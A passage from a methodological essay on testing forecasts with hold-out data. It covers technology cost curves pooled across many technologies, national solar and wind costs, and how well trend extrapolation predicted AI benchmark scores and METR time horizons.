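The other example compared two models of American wheat consumption over only 16 quarters. One model's mean squared error was 19 per cent lower than the other's, and the difference was significant under Ashley's resampling test, with p-values mostly between 0.003 and 0.03. Sixteen quarters were enough to show this because the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99. Both models made one extreme error, in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the improvement was still 15 per cent, but the typical p-value rose to 0.08.

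For annual technology data, 40 one-year test errors require 40 held-out years, and few cost records are that long in total. A single technology's record can therefore show that a method fails badly, but it can rarely show which of two reasonable methods is slightly better. A researcher can look for more evidence in the records of other technologies, or run surrogate data through the same test to see how often chance would produce an equally good result.

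### The case against holding data out

If a short test period proves little, a researcher may do better to fit the methods on every year and compare them on the full record. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argued for this approach for comparing models. He wrote that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, such as those from two published surveys, but that most later researchers had used it to compare models they had fitted themselves. He considers full-sample methods simpler and more compelling for that task.

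Extra parameters always improve the fit, so a full-sample comparison has to correct for them. One way is to test whether an extra parameter differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Another is to use the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each model by a fixed amount per parameter. Both methods use all the data to estimate the parameters and to judge the result, whereas a hold-out test uses a separate part of the data for each task.

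Splitting the data reduces statistical power, as Inoue and Kilian pointed out in a 2005 paper. Hansen and Timmermann accept this in *Comment*, a reply published alongside Diebold's article, and agree that a hold-out test has little power to show whether a larger model's extra parameters differ from zero.

They defend hold-out tests on the grounds that chance favours larger models much less often on new data than on the data used for fitting. Suppose a researcher adds $k$ worthless variables to a model that is already correct, and the errors have a variance of 1. On the fitting data, the larger model's sum of squared errors is always lower than the smaller model's, by $k$ on average. On a new sample of the same size, it is higher by $k$ on average, because the fitted coefficients reflect noise that does not recur. With one worthless variable, the larger model has the lower sum every time on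 the fitting data, but only about 35 per cent of the time on the new data. The gap between the two average differences, $2k$, is the basis of Akaike's penalty.

The difference grows when researchers search through many models. Hansen and Timmermann simulated samples of 50 observations in which none of the available variables had any predictive value. They tried every model with a fixed number of variables and counted how often the best one beat the true model by a margin that a single worthless model would reach 5 per cent of the time on the fitting data. With 25 variables to choose from, the best model reached that margin in more than 70 per cent of the simulations when they judged the models on the fitting data. When they used new data, the rate for four-variable models did not reach 5 per cent until there were 20 variables to choose from, which makes 4,845 models.

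This protection depends on holding the larger model to the ordinary threshold, and some newer tests deliberately compensate larger models for the error added by estimating more parameters. Searching over split points can also undo the protection. The simulation favors hold-out tests more than most technology records would, since its second sample is as large as the first and the underlying process does not change between them. Diebold allows that a hold-out test may be harder to trick through data mining when samples are small. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both kinds of result, and regard good hold-out performance as more suspect when the same model fits the earlier data poorly.

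Part of the disagreement is about which question the test should answer. Clark and McCracken distinguish how accurate a model would be with unlimited data from how accurate it is when its parameters are estimated from the available sample. A larger model can be true and still forecast worse than a smaller one, because the forecaster cannot estimate its extra parameters precisely.

The choice between drift and "no change" is a simple case. Leaving out a true drift of $\mu$ adds $\mu^2h^2$ to the expected squared error at horizon $h$. Estimating it from $m$ yearly changes adds $K^2h^2/m$, where $K$ is the yearly volatility. Including the drift therefore pays only if

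$$|\mu| > \frac{K}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With a volatility of 0.10 and five yearly changes, the limit is 0.045. For a technology whose cost truly falls by 3 per cent a year, assuming no change would then give better forecasts. With fifteen yearly changes the limit drops to 0.026, and the drift is worth including. A full-sample test of whether the drift is zero does not measure whether including it improves forecasts, although a forecaster could also estimate $\mu$ and $K$ from the full record and apply this rule directly.

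Full-sample methods also rely on assumptions that technology data may violate. For years 1 to 9 of the invented series, the curve with a squared term beats the straight line by 14.5 points on the Akaike criterion, where a lead of 10 is usually considered decisive. A standard significance test on the squared term gives a p-value below 0.002. Yet the curve's forecast for year 12 was much worse than the line's. Both calculations treat each year's distance from the trend as independent noise, so three slow years in a row look like strong evidence of a permanent bend.

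Holding out some of those nine years would not have helped a forecaster in year 9. When both methods are fitted to years 1 to 6 and tested on years 7 to 9, the curve again does better, with a root mean squared error of 0.134 against 0.164 for the line. The plateau fills the whole test period, so both approaches favour the curve, which bends towards it.

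## Pooling the errors of many technologies

A single technology's record seldom contains enough new outcomes to show which of two reasonable methods is more accurate. Researchers can get more outcomes by running the same hindcast on many technologies and combining the errors. They can then see which method is more accurate on average and how wide a forecast range needs to be. For this to work, the technologies must be similar enough that errors on one help predict errors on another, but independent enough that one event doesn't make all the forecasts wrong at once.

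### Six rules on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used this approach to compare six rules for forecasting unit cost. Their records for 62 technologies each span 10 to 39 years and come from research articles, government reports and market research. They included a record if the unit stayed the same throughout and both cost and production figures covered at least ten years without a gap.

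| Rule | What the log of unit cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Exponential trend (generalised Moore's law) | Time |
| Wright's law | Log of cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright's law | Log of cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Log of the current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Logs of the current year's production and of cumulative production before it |
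| Nordhaus | Time and log of cumulative production |

At each forecast origin, they fitted every rule by least squares to all the earlier data, then forecast each later year. For the rules that use production, they supplied the actual production figures for the later years, so those hindcasts were conditional on actual production.

The Nordhaus rule fitted the early data well and then made large, erratic forecast errors, so they dropped it. The rule combines the exponential trend with Wright's law:

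$$y_t = c_0 + c_1 t + c_2 \ln X_t$$

If the log of production, $\ln X_t$, rises by a steady $g$ a year, adding $\delta$ to $c_2$ and subtracting $g\delta$ from $c_1$ changes the fitted curve only by a constant, which $c_0$ absorbs. Both pairs of values therefore fit the early data equally well. If growth later changes to $g'$, a forecast $h$ years ahead that uses the wrong pair is off by $\delta(g'-g)h$. With $\delta = 1$ and growth slowing from 0.15 to 0.10, the ten-year forecast is too low by 0.5 in logs, or 39 per cent. Real growth is never perfectly steady, but in a short record it is often steady enough to cause this problem.

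The other five rules produced 37,745 errors, or 7,549 each. Errors from the same technology resemble one another, and they grow with the horizon, so a plain average would have been hard to interpret. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a mixed-effects model, which separates the effect of the rule from that of the technology. For rule $f$, technology $d$ and horizon $h$, the model is

$$\sqrt{|\text{log error}|} = (\alpha_f + a_d) + (\beta_f + b_d)\,h + \varepsilon$$

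Each rule has its own intercept $\alpha_f$ and slope $\beta_f$. The adjustments $a_d$ and $b_d$ account for some technologies being easier to forecast than others, and the model treats them as random draws from a two-dimensional normal distribution. That distribution has three parameters, and three more describe the remaining noise, including the correlation between neighbouring origins and target years. The model therefore has 16 parameters, whereas fitting a separate line to each technology and rule would have taken 620.

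With logs to base 10, the intercepts all lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and the slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. An intercept of 0.17 and a slope of 0.025 correspond to a typical error of about 9 per cent one year ahead, a factor of 1.5 ten years ahead and a factor of 2.8 twenty years ahead.

Wright's law did best, with the exponential trend close behind. The difference in their slopes was borderline significant at the 5 per cent level. Goddard's rule was significantly worse at short horizons. The rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was worse at long horizons, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its extra parameter.

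The near tie has the same cause as the failure of the Nordhaus rule. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every record, and Wright's law and the exponential trend are equivalent when growth is steady. In that case, the exponent in Wright's law should equal the yearly fall in log cost divided by the yearly growth in log cumulative production, and the fitted exponents clustered tightly around that ratio. Telling the two rules apart would require more technologies whose production had stalled or suddenly accelerated than the database contained.

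Forecast error depended far more on the technology than on the rule. The intercept adjustments spanned about 0.27 across technologies but only 0.03 across rules, and the slope adjustments spanned 0.033 and 0.004 respectively. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Knowing how erratic a technology is therefore helps a forecaster judge how wrong a forecast might be much more than choosing among these five rules does.

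### Putting errors on a common scale

Farmer and Lafond used that fact to predict the size of each error from the training period alone, and then checked the predictions. Nagy and colleagues had instead estimated each technology's typical error from the hindcast itself.

Some such adjustment is necessary because volatility varies widely between technologies. The standard deviation of yearly changes in log cost is 0.02 for neoprene rubber and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. In an average of squared errors, one typical DNA sequencing error would outweigh a thousand typical neoprene errors. The technologies that improved fastest were also the most volatile (a linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0.87), so an average of raw errors would mostly measure how well a method forecasts fast-moving electronics and genomics.

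Their hindcast covered 53 technologies and went as follows:

1. Take the latest five yearly changes in log cost, and compute their average $\hat{\mu}$ and standard deviation $\hat{K}$.
2. Forecast every later year in the record by adding $\hat{\mu}$ a year to the latest value.
3. Move the origin forward one year and repeat. This gives 8,212 possible forecasts, and the main analysis uses the 6,391 that reach at most 20 years ahead.
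4. Divide each log error by $\hat{K}$.
5. Divide the result by $\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/5}$, where $\tau$ is the horizon, to allow for the growth of errors with distance.
6. Compare the rescaled errors with a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom.

The last two steps follow from the error variance of a random walk with drift. If the yearly shocks are normal and independent with standard deviation $K$, an error divided by $K\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}$ has a standard normal distribution. Replacing $K$ with its estimate $\hat{K}$ gives a Student distribution with $m - 1$ degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails.

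In the invented cost series, the five changes up to year 9 average −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The forecast for year 12 is −0.78, and the log error is −0.26. Dividing the error by the standard deviation gives −6.0, and dividing that by $\sqrt{3 + 9/5}$ gives −2.7. Under the Student distribution, an error at least this large in either direction occurs about 5 per cent of the time. Under a normal distribution it would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that it was extraordinary. For DRAM, a type of computer memory with a volatility of 0.38, the same raw error of −0.26 would be unremarkable.

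If the model holds, the rescaled errors for every technology and every horizon come from one distribution, so researchers can pool a two-year error for DRAM and a fifteen-year error for milk in the same test.

The errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to $\tau + \tau^2/5$. This is a meaningful success, because they would have grown faster if rates of improvement had changed a lot over time. But the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

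### Testing against surrogate data

A factor of two could in principle be bad luck. Ordinary significance tests cannot settle the matter, because thousands of overlapping forecasts are far from independent. In addition, Farmer and Lafond's formula for correlated shocks is inaccurate when the window has only five changes. They therefore used surrogate data, which are artificial series from a known model, to find out what luck alone would do:

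1. For each technology, simulate a cost series as long as the real one, with the drift and volatility of the full record.
2. Run the same hindcast on the artificial series, with the same windows, overlaps and horizons.
3. Compute the same summary, such as the mean squared rescaled error at each horizon.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and see where the real result falls among the artificial ones.

The artificial forecasts overlap exactly as the real ones do, so the researcher need not work out how much the overlap matters.

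The simulated model lets part of each shock carry over into the next year:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

A positive $\theta$ makes a good or bad year more likely to be followed by another of the same kind. The correlation between neighbouring yearly changes is $\theta/(1+\theta^2)$. Farmer and Lafond tested three values of $\theta$. Each p-value in the last column is the share of artificial data sets whose pooled errors were further from the Student distribution than the real errors were. They measured this distance in three ways.

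| $\theta$ | Correlation between neighbouring changes | Size of errors at each horizon | p-values for the pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Predictions far too small | Smaller than for 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | Predictions too small up to six years ahead, just acceptable beyond | 0.001, 0.002 and 0.011 |
| 0.63 | 0.45 | Predictions within the 95% band throughout | 0.16, 0.20 and 0.21 |

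The test clearly rejects independent shocks. Evidence from outside the hindcast supports this, since $\theta$ was positive in 35 of the 45 individual records that gave a usable estimate. The support for $\theta = 0.63$ is weaker than the table suggests, because Farmer and Lafond tuned that value to the hindcast errors, using 3,000 simulated data sets for each candidate. For a fair test, they would also have had to refit $\theta$ to every artificial data set. That would have brought the artificial results closer to the Student distribution, so the real data would have stood out more and the p-values would probably have been lower.

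It is unclear why the $\theta$ fitted to the hindcast errors is so much higher than the estimates from individual records. Many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and Farmer and Lafond note that averaging a random walk creates correlation between its changes. If cost moves continuously, averaging alone produces a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to a $\theta$ of 0.27. This is almost exactly the average of the individual estimates, so something else must explain the higher fitted value. One candidate is drift that changes over time, which would enlarge the forecast errors and so raise the fitted $\theta$. The individual estimates are also unreliable because the records are so short, and Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether their model is correctly specified.

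The forecasts may also have been biased, since costs at longer horizons tended to end up higher than forecast. The bias was not significant for horizons up to 11 years, and few technologies remain beyond that.

### Applying the pooled result to one technology

Pooling leaves the central forecast for a technology unchanged, because the drift still comes from that technology's own record. It changes the range. With correlated shocks, the standard deviation of the forecast error becomes approximately

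$$\hat{K}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\theta)^2 A - 2\theta\,(1 + A/m)}{1+\theta^2}}, \qquad A = \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

All eleven yearly changes in the invented series can now be used to forecast year 17 from year 12. The drift is −0.095, the volatility is 0.048 and the central forecast is 22 per cent of the year 1 cost. If shocks were independent, the 95 per cent range would run from 17 to 29 per cent. With a $\theta$ of 0.63, it runs from 15 to 32 per cent, which is 30 per cent wider on a log scale. Eleven changes are too few to estimate $\theta$ usefully, so the extra width comes entirely from data on other technologies.

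Applying pooled errors to a new technology makes sense only if that technology behaves like those in the pool. Nagy and colleagues make this assumption in their key postulate, that the same kind of process generates every technology's costs and only the parameters differ.

### Which technologies supply the errors

The number of forecasts from each record grows with the square of its length, so a few long records dominate the pool. The next table applies Farmer and Lafond's procedure to the record lengths they list.

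| Horizon | Technologies | Forecasts | Share from American milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 | 684 | 11% |
| 10 years | 26 | 278 | 23% |
| 20 years | 9 | 121 | 45% |

Milk accounts for a fifth of the forecasts at all horizons up to 20 years, and milk, primary aluminium, primary magnesium, transistors, DRAM and solar modules together account for 55 per cent. The 121 forecasts made 20 years ahead overlap heavily, because the records behind them are long enough for only 11 non-overlapping 20-year periods, three of them for milk. There is therefore much less evidence on 20-year forecasts, the kind most useful for energy or climate policy, than the total of 6,391 errors suggests.

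Farmer and Lafond were aware of the imbalance and reported that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively, which suggests that the results do not depend on milk's large share of the forecasts. But equal weighting creates another imbalance, because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals. They supply 42 per cent of the forecasts in the main analysis but would have 74 per cent of the weight under equal weighting.

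Raising the longest horizon from 20 years to 73 also had little effect, but nearly four fifths of the added forecasts are for milk, as are all those beyond 34 years. A test on random halves of the data shows that no small group of technologies accounts for the result, though each half has much the same mix of technologies as the whole collection.

This mix may well be atypical. Both studies used whatever data were available, and most of the chemical records come from the book published in 1972. Those records end before the 1973 oil shock, which raised raw material and energy costs for much of the chemical industry. A hindcast on them covers a fairly calm period, so it may make forecasting look easier than it was later.

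Nagy and colleagues argue that including many independent data sets helps make biases in the database random rather than systematic. That works for measurement errors that differ from one record to the next, but not for a bias that most of the records share, such as researchers' tendency to publish cost curves for products that became cheaper. Their pool was less exposed to this bias in one respect, because they did not require a significant fall in cost over the full record. For example, they included refined cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond excluded.

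Lafond and colleagues tried to limit the imbalance when they assembled their 51 records. They left out some very long series that would have supplied a disproportionate share of the errors, and removed records for technologies too similar to others in the set, such as additional ones for solar modules.

### Shocks that hit many technologies at once

Even a representative pool would hold less information than its size suggests if the same events affected many of its members. A rise in energy prices, a recession or a mistake in the inflation index can push many costs off trend in the same year. If $n$ technologies have equally volatile errors and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average error is as precise as that of

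$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent technologies. For the mean squared error, $\rho^2$ takes the place of $\rho$, provided that the errors are normal. The table applies both formulas to 53 technologies.

| Correlation between technologies | Independent technologies, for measuring bias | Independent technologies, for measuring squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 17 |
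| 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Pooling is therefore much better at showing how large errors usually are than at showing whether a method is slightly optimistic. If the errors of different technologies have a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of independent technologies for estimating bias can never exceed ten, however many are added.

Neither study allowed for shocks that hit several technologies at once. Farmer and Lafond simulated each technology's surrogate series separately, and the mixed-effects model treats the noise in different technologies as unrelated. If real shocks are shared, the bands from the surrogate data are too narrow. Wider bands might no longer exclude a $\theta$ of 0.25, which the test rejected only narrowly at short horizons. The rejection of shocks that are independent from year to year is safer, because those predictions were off by a factor of two.

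The records start and stop in different decades, which gives some protection against shared shocks. A shock in 1965, for example, cannot affect both a chemical whose record ends in 1972 and a laser diode whose record starts later. The chemicals are more exposed to shared shocks because their records cover many of the same years.

### National costs of solar and wind power

In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (26 November 2026), Baumgärtner and Farmer measured this kind of dependence directly. They pooled countries instead of technologies, using about 20,000 data points on the cost of solar and onshore wind power, from more than 60 countries for each technology.

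They split the cost of electricity into components and forecast each one separately. Solar modules sell at similar prices almost everywhere, so they used the global model of Lafond and colleagues for modules without retesting it. Most of the new testing concerned balance-of-system costs, which vary widely between countries and cover everything else needed to build a plant, such as other equipment, installation and permits.

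Forty-two countries had data on balance-of-system costs for solar. To find out how many independent series these amounted to, Baumgärtner and Farmer took the yearly changes and computed the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their covariance matrix, which show how the total variation divides among separate patterns of movement. The effective number is

$$N^* = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

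It equals the number of series when they vary independently and by equal amounts, and equals 1 when they all move together. For solar it was 5, though another passage in the paper gives 9. Equally volatile series would give 5 if every pair had a correlation of about 0.42. For wind it was 17, from 59 national series.

They got more independent information by forecasting each country's deviation from the global average. For solar this raised the effective number from 5 to 15, and for wind from 17 to 22. The deviation $x_{jt}$ for country $j$, in logs, follows

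$$x_{j,t+1} = \rho\, x_{jt} + \sigma n_{jt}$$

Here $\rho$, which is the same for all countries, is the share of the gap that remains after a year (about 0.85 for solar and 0.7 for wind), and $n_{jt}$ is a random shock. An expensive country therefore tends to move back towards the average over several years, perhaps because installers and regulators learn from practice abroad.

The out-of-sample test used five-year moving windows for training and the remaining later years for testing. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and actual deviations was about 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. This shows that countries' deviations persist, but it is weak evidence for the model. The model shrinks every country's deviation by the same proportion, which leaves the correlation almost unchanged, so a forecast of no change would have scored about as well.

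A more demanding test used the probability integral transform to check the forecast ranges. Surrogate data from the same model showed how much the results could vary by chance, and the results for both solar and wind stayed within the 95 per cent bands.

The test used some information from after the forecast date. Baumgärtner and Farmer measured each deviation from the actual global average in the target year, which a forecaster would also have had to predict. For wind, they took $\rho$ as given and re-estimated only the size of the shocks in each window. Their result therefore supports the model of how countries differ, but it does not test the global trend, which accounts for most of the fall in solar costs and which they took from the earlier work on many technologies.

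Baumgärtner and Farmer also compared ways of forecasting solar balance-of-system costs. Fitting Wright's law with a separate exponent for each country produced visibly larger errors than three rules that use one rate of learning or improvement for all countries. The difference is significant at the 1 per cent level in standard tests, but they advise treating those tests with care because they ignore the correlation between countries. The five-year windows also put the separate exponents at a disadvantage, since estimating them requires more data. They calculate that a country needs about 15 data points before its own exponent is worth estimating. In every country that had that many, the shared exponent lay within the 90 per cent confidence interval for the national one.

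The three sharing rules had similar errors in the hindcast, which therefore gave no clear ranking of their central forecasts. The global model did better than national learning with a shared exponent on the continuous ranked probability score, which also accounts for the width of the range, at every horizon except one year. The national version assumes that costs in different countries drift apart over time, and its ranges were wider than they needed to be for the actual outcomes.

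The wind turbine data had only two series, one for Chinese manufacturers and one for Western manufacturers. With so little independent data, the surrogate test could not reject either a model in which both groups learn from global production or one in which each group learns only from its own production.

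## Hold-out tests of trends in AI capability

Records of AI capability are even shorter than most cost records, and each observation is a dated model release rather than a yearly cost. Forecasters have still extrapolated from them a year or more ahead, and several of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

### Models in place of years

AI models come out at irregular intervals, so the horizon has to be measured in elapsed time and not in number of observations. Suppose the first model in the training period came out at time $t_1$ with log capability $y_1$, and the last at $t_n$ with $y_n$. The drift forecast for a later date $t$ is then

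$$\hat{y}_t = y_n + \frac{y_n - y_1}{t_n - t_1}\,(t - t_n)$$

The last value is a less reliable starting point for forecasting AI capability than for forecasting costs, because a model's score depends on the choice of tasks and on how much effort the testers put into prompts and tools. These errors affect one model and may not carry over to the next, which is a reason to prefer a fitted line to the drift method.

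The forecaster must also decide which models to include. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so models of the same age can differ widely in capability. In data collected by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.2-1B, both from September 2024, scored 56 and 17 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of what the best AI will be able to do by some date usually include only models that scored higher than every earlier one.

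Testing a forecast only on models that set records biases the result. If no model sets a record for six months, those months contribute no errors, even though a rising trend would have predicted progress that did not happen. A fairer test compares the forecast with the best score so far at fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter.

### Floors, ceilings and saturation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the logistic S-curve to benchmark scores:

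$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The curve is steepest at 50 per cent, so an increase in capability that lifts a score from 50 to 60 per cent would lift a score of 95 per cent only to about 97.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to its ceiling. Even a poor forecasting method then has small errors in percentage points. One remedy is to measure errors on the logit scale, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the score as a fraction. On that scale, going from 50 to 60 per cent is about as large a change as going from 95 to 97.

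Ho and colleagues instead combined 38 benchmarks, fitting the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Because many models had been tested on several of the benchmarks, the researchers could place easy and hard ones on a single scale and continue the capability series after individual benchmarks had saturated. This approach assumes that one number describes a model's capability, but Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

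### A test on 38 language models

Pimpale and colleagues tested methods for predicting the scores of 38 openly available language models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They sorted the models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth. This is a rolling-origin test with an expanding window and three origins.

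The first round compared four predictors of a model's benchmark score. Errors are root mean squared errors, with scores running from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Test error |
|---|---|
| PC-1, a single number summarising the model's scores on other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers | 0.080 |
| Log of the computing power used in training | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

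An error of 0.068 means that predictions typically missed by about seven percentage points. But this round tested only the step from the predictor to the score, because it used the actual value of the predictor for each held-out model, much as the conditional tests of Wright's law used actual production. A forecaster using PC-1 would need the new model's results on the other five benchmarks, which are not available before the model exists. Release date is the only one of the four predictors that does not itself have to be forecast.

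Release date came last largely because this round included every model, small or large. A second round tested the whole forecast, from release date or computing power to benchmark score, and counted errors only for models that set records.

| Path to the benchmark score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
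| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

In this test, the best forecasting method starts from release date. But few models set records, so some of the differences between methods may be noise. Pimpale and colleagues skipped any group in which no model set a record, which could hide periods of slow progress.

Neither round included a simple baseline, and some of the benchmarks were easy to predict. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, random guessing scores about 25 per cent, and every model in the data scored between 23 and 38 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent for every model would have been within eight points every time. At least one score in the data also looks like a measurement error. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1 per cent on the hardest mathematics problems, whereas its predecessor scored 38 per cent.

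The main weakness is the short horizon. Going by the listed release dates, the first group spans about ten months and each later group only two or three. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some test windows lasted two months and that they had little evidence about longer periods, but they then used the method to forecast about a year ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

These forecasts used the path from release date through Elo, which had come second in the test, because Elo ratings were public for almost all leading models. They covered three benchmarks that test AI systems as agents, using tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of cybersecurity competition tasks, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research problems, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts. One set of forecasts assumed a simple agent set-up, and another assumed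 the best published set-ups.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores reached by the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-ups | Best score reached | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 88% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 62% |
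| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 | 1.1 |

With the best set-ups, the forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The hindcast error for this path was 9.5 points, so the SWE-bench error is ordinary and the Cybench error is rather large. The Cybench error is more than two and a half times the SWE-bench error in points, but a little under twice as large on the logit scale, because the SWE-bench scores are nearer the ceiling. Scores from the best set-ups do not test the forecasts for simple set-ups on these two benchmarks.

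On RE-Bench, the forecast of 0.73 was far below the actual score of 1.13, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The forecast relied on data from testers who had made little effort to get the best out of the models, and the score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach the expert level of 1 around December 2026, with a 95 per cent range from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached it by the end of 2025, which is inside the range, but the range spans almost eight years, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

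The median forecast of the people surveyed missed by slightly more than the trend method's forecast for the best set-ups on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and was almost exactly right on RE-Bench. Epoch AI also lists results for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best score 40.7, and for OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, where the median was 60 per cent and the best score 72.6. The median was too low on four of the five benchmarks, but the best score was far above it only on Cybench and OSWorld.

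Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024. None of the 38 models in the hindcast was a reasoning model, so the test could not show how well the method would forecast the performance of such models.

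### Hindcasts across the arrival of reasoning models

Ho and colleagues extended the trend in record-setting AI capability from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model. They chose the date to fall just before reasoning models arrived, so the result is closer to a stress test than to an estimate of typical error. The capability scores also appear to come from a fit to the whole data set, in which case a forecaster in 2024 would have seen somewhat different scores.

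The forecast error depends on how much history the forecaster fits. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, a rise of 0.17 a year. Extending that rate to August 2025 gives 2.01, but GPT-5 scored 2.65. Ho and colleagues estimate a long-run rate of 0.55 a year, which gives 2.45 when extended from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A forecaster at the time could not have had exactly that rate, because the estimate includes later models. In September 2024, a short window would have suggested that progress was slowing, just before it sped up.

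Ho and colleagues also searched the full record for a structural break. They found one around April 2024, when the rate rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 a year, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. In simulated data without acceleration, the same procedure gave a false positive 38 per cent of the time on average, so this estimate alone is weak evidence of a break.

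*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) shows a method failing at the same point. The study examines whether saturated benchmarks can still reveal differences between models. An AI judge reads pairs of correct solutions and decides which came from the more capable model. The researchers calibrate these judgements on reference models of known capability, then predict how newer models will do on harder questions. They group models by the half-year of their release and normally use each group as references for the next.

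In mathematics, references from late 2024 gave accurate estimates for three non-reasoning models from early 2025, with a mean squared error of 0.24. For five reasoning models from the same half-year, the error was 6.20, and the method underestimated each model by at least two units on the study's capability scale.

The study also varied the age of the references but kept the same targets, eight models from early 2026. The results cover only science questions.

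| Reference models from | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Early 2025 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 10.39 | 3.2 |

The last error is about as large as the error from a forecast of no progress since 2023. By the study's overall estimates, the average science capability of its models rose by 3.2 units between 2023 and early 2026. Comparisons with such old models apparently gave the judge almost no information about 2026 models. Error also grew when the targets were older than the references, so the cause was not simply that newer models were more capable.

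These figures describe a method that measures existing models and does not extrapolate a trend. Its baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes no progress and gives each new model the average capability of the reference models. By the study's overall estimates, average science capability rose by 0.62 between early and late 2025. A forecast that added the same rise again would have missed the early 2026 average by 0.17, while a forecast of no change would have missed it by 0.45.

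### Time horizons and the choice of window

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses an indicator with no fixed ceiling, the 50 per cent time horizon. A model's horizon is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR introduced the indicator in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks were mostly in software.

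In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, the fitted doubling time depends strongly on the first year included.

| Models included in the fit | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 fit with revised tasks keeps the original estimates for the three oldest models. Changing the window matters more here than changing the tasks. But these fits include models from late 2025, so nobody could have made them early that year.

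A forecaster in March 2025 could have worked out the following from METR's original measurements of three models.

| Period | Change in time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5.4 to 9.2 minutes | 18 months |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 9.2 to 56 minutes | 3.6 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 to 56 minutes | 6.9 months |

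A single-split test with the cut after GPT-4 would have strongly supported the seven-month trend. Extending the trend from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes gives 55 minutes for February 2025, and the measured value was 56. The faster growth would have shown up only in a test that included dates between GPT-4 and February 2025, and it followed a near-plateau. The invented cost series has a similar pattern, stalling between years 6 and 8 and then falling quickly. The data available by March 2025 fitted both a return to the old trend line and the start of a new rate.

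Measurement error made the two explanations harder to tell apart. METR's range for GPT-4o's time horizon was 4 to 18 minutes. If the true value was 18 minutes, the doubling time after GPT-4o was nearly six months instead of 3.6.

Ho and colleagues note that the first paper had nevertheless raised the possibility that the doubling time had shortened to four months in 2024. The next table projects the horizon at both rates, starting from one hour in March 2025.

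| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 2.2 hours | 7 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 4 hours | 32 hours |
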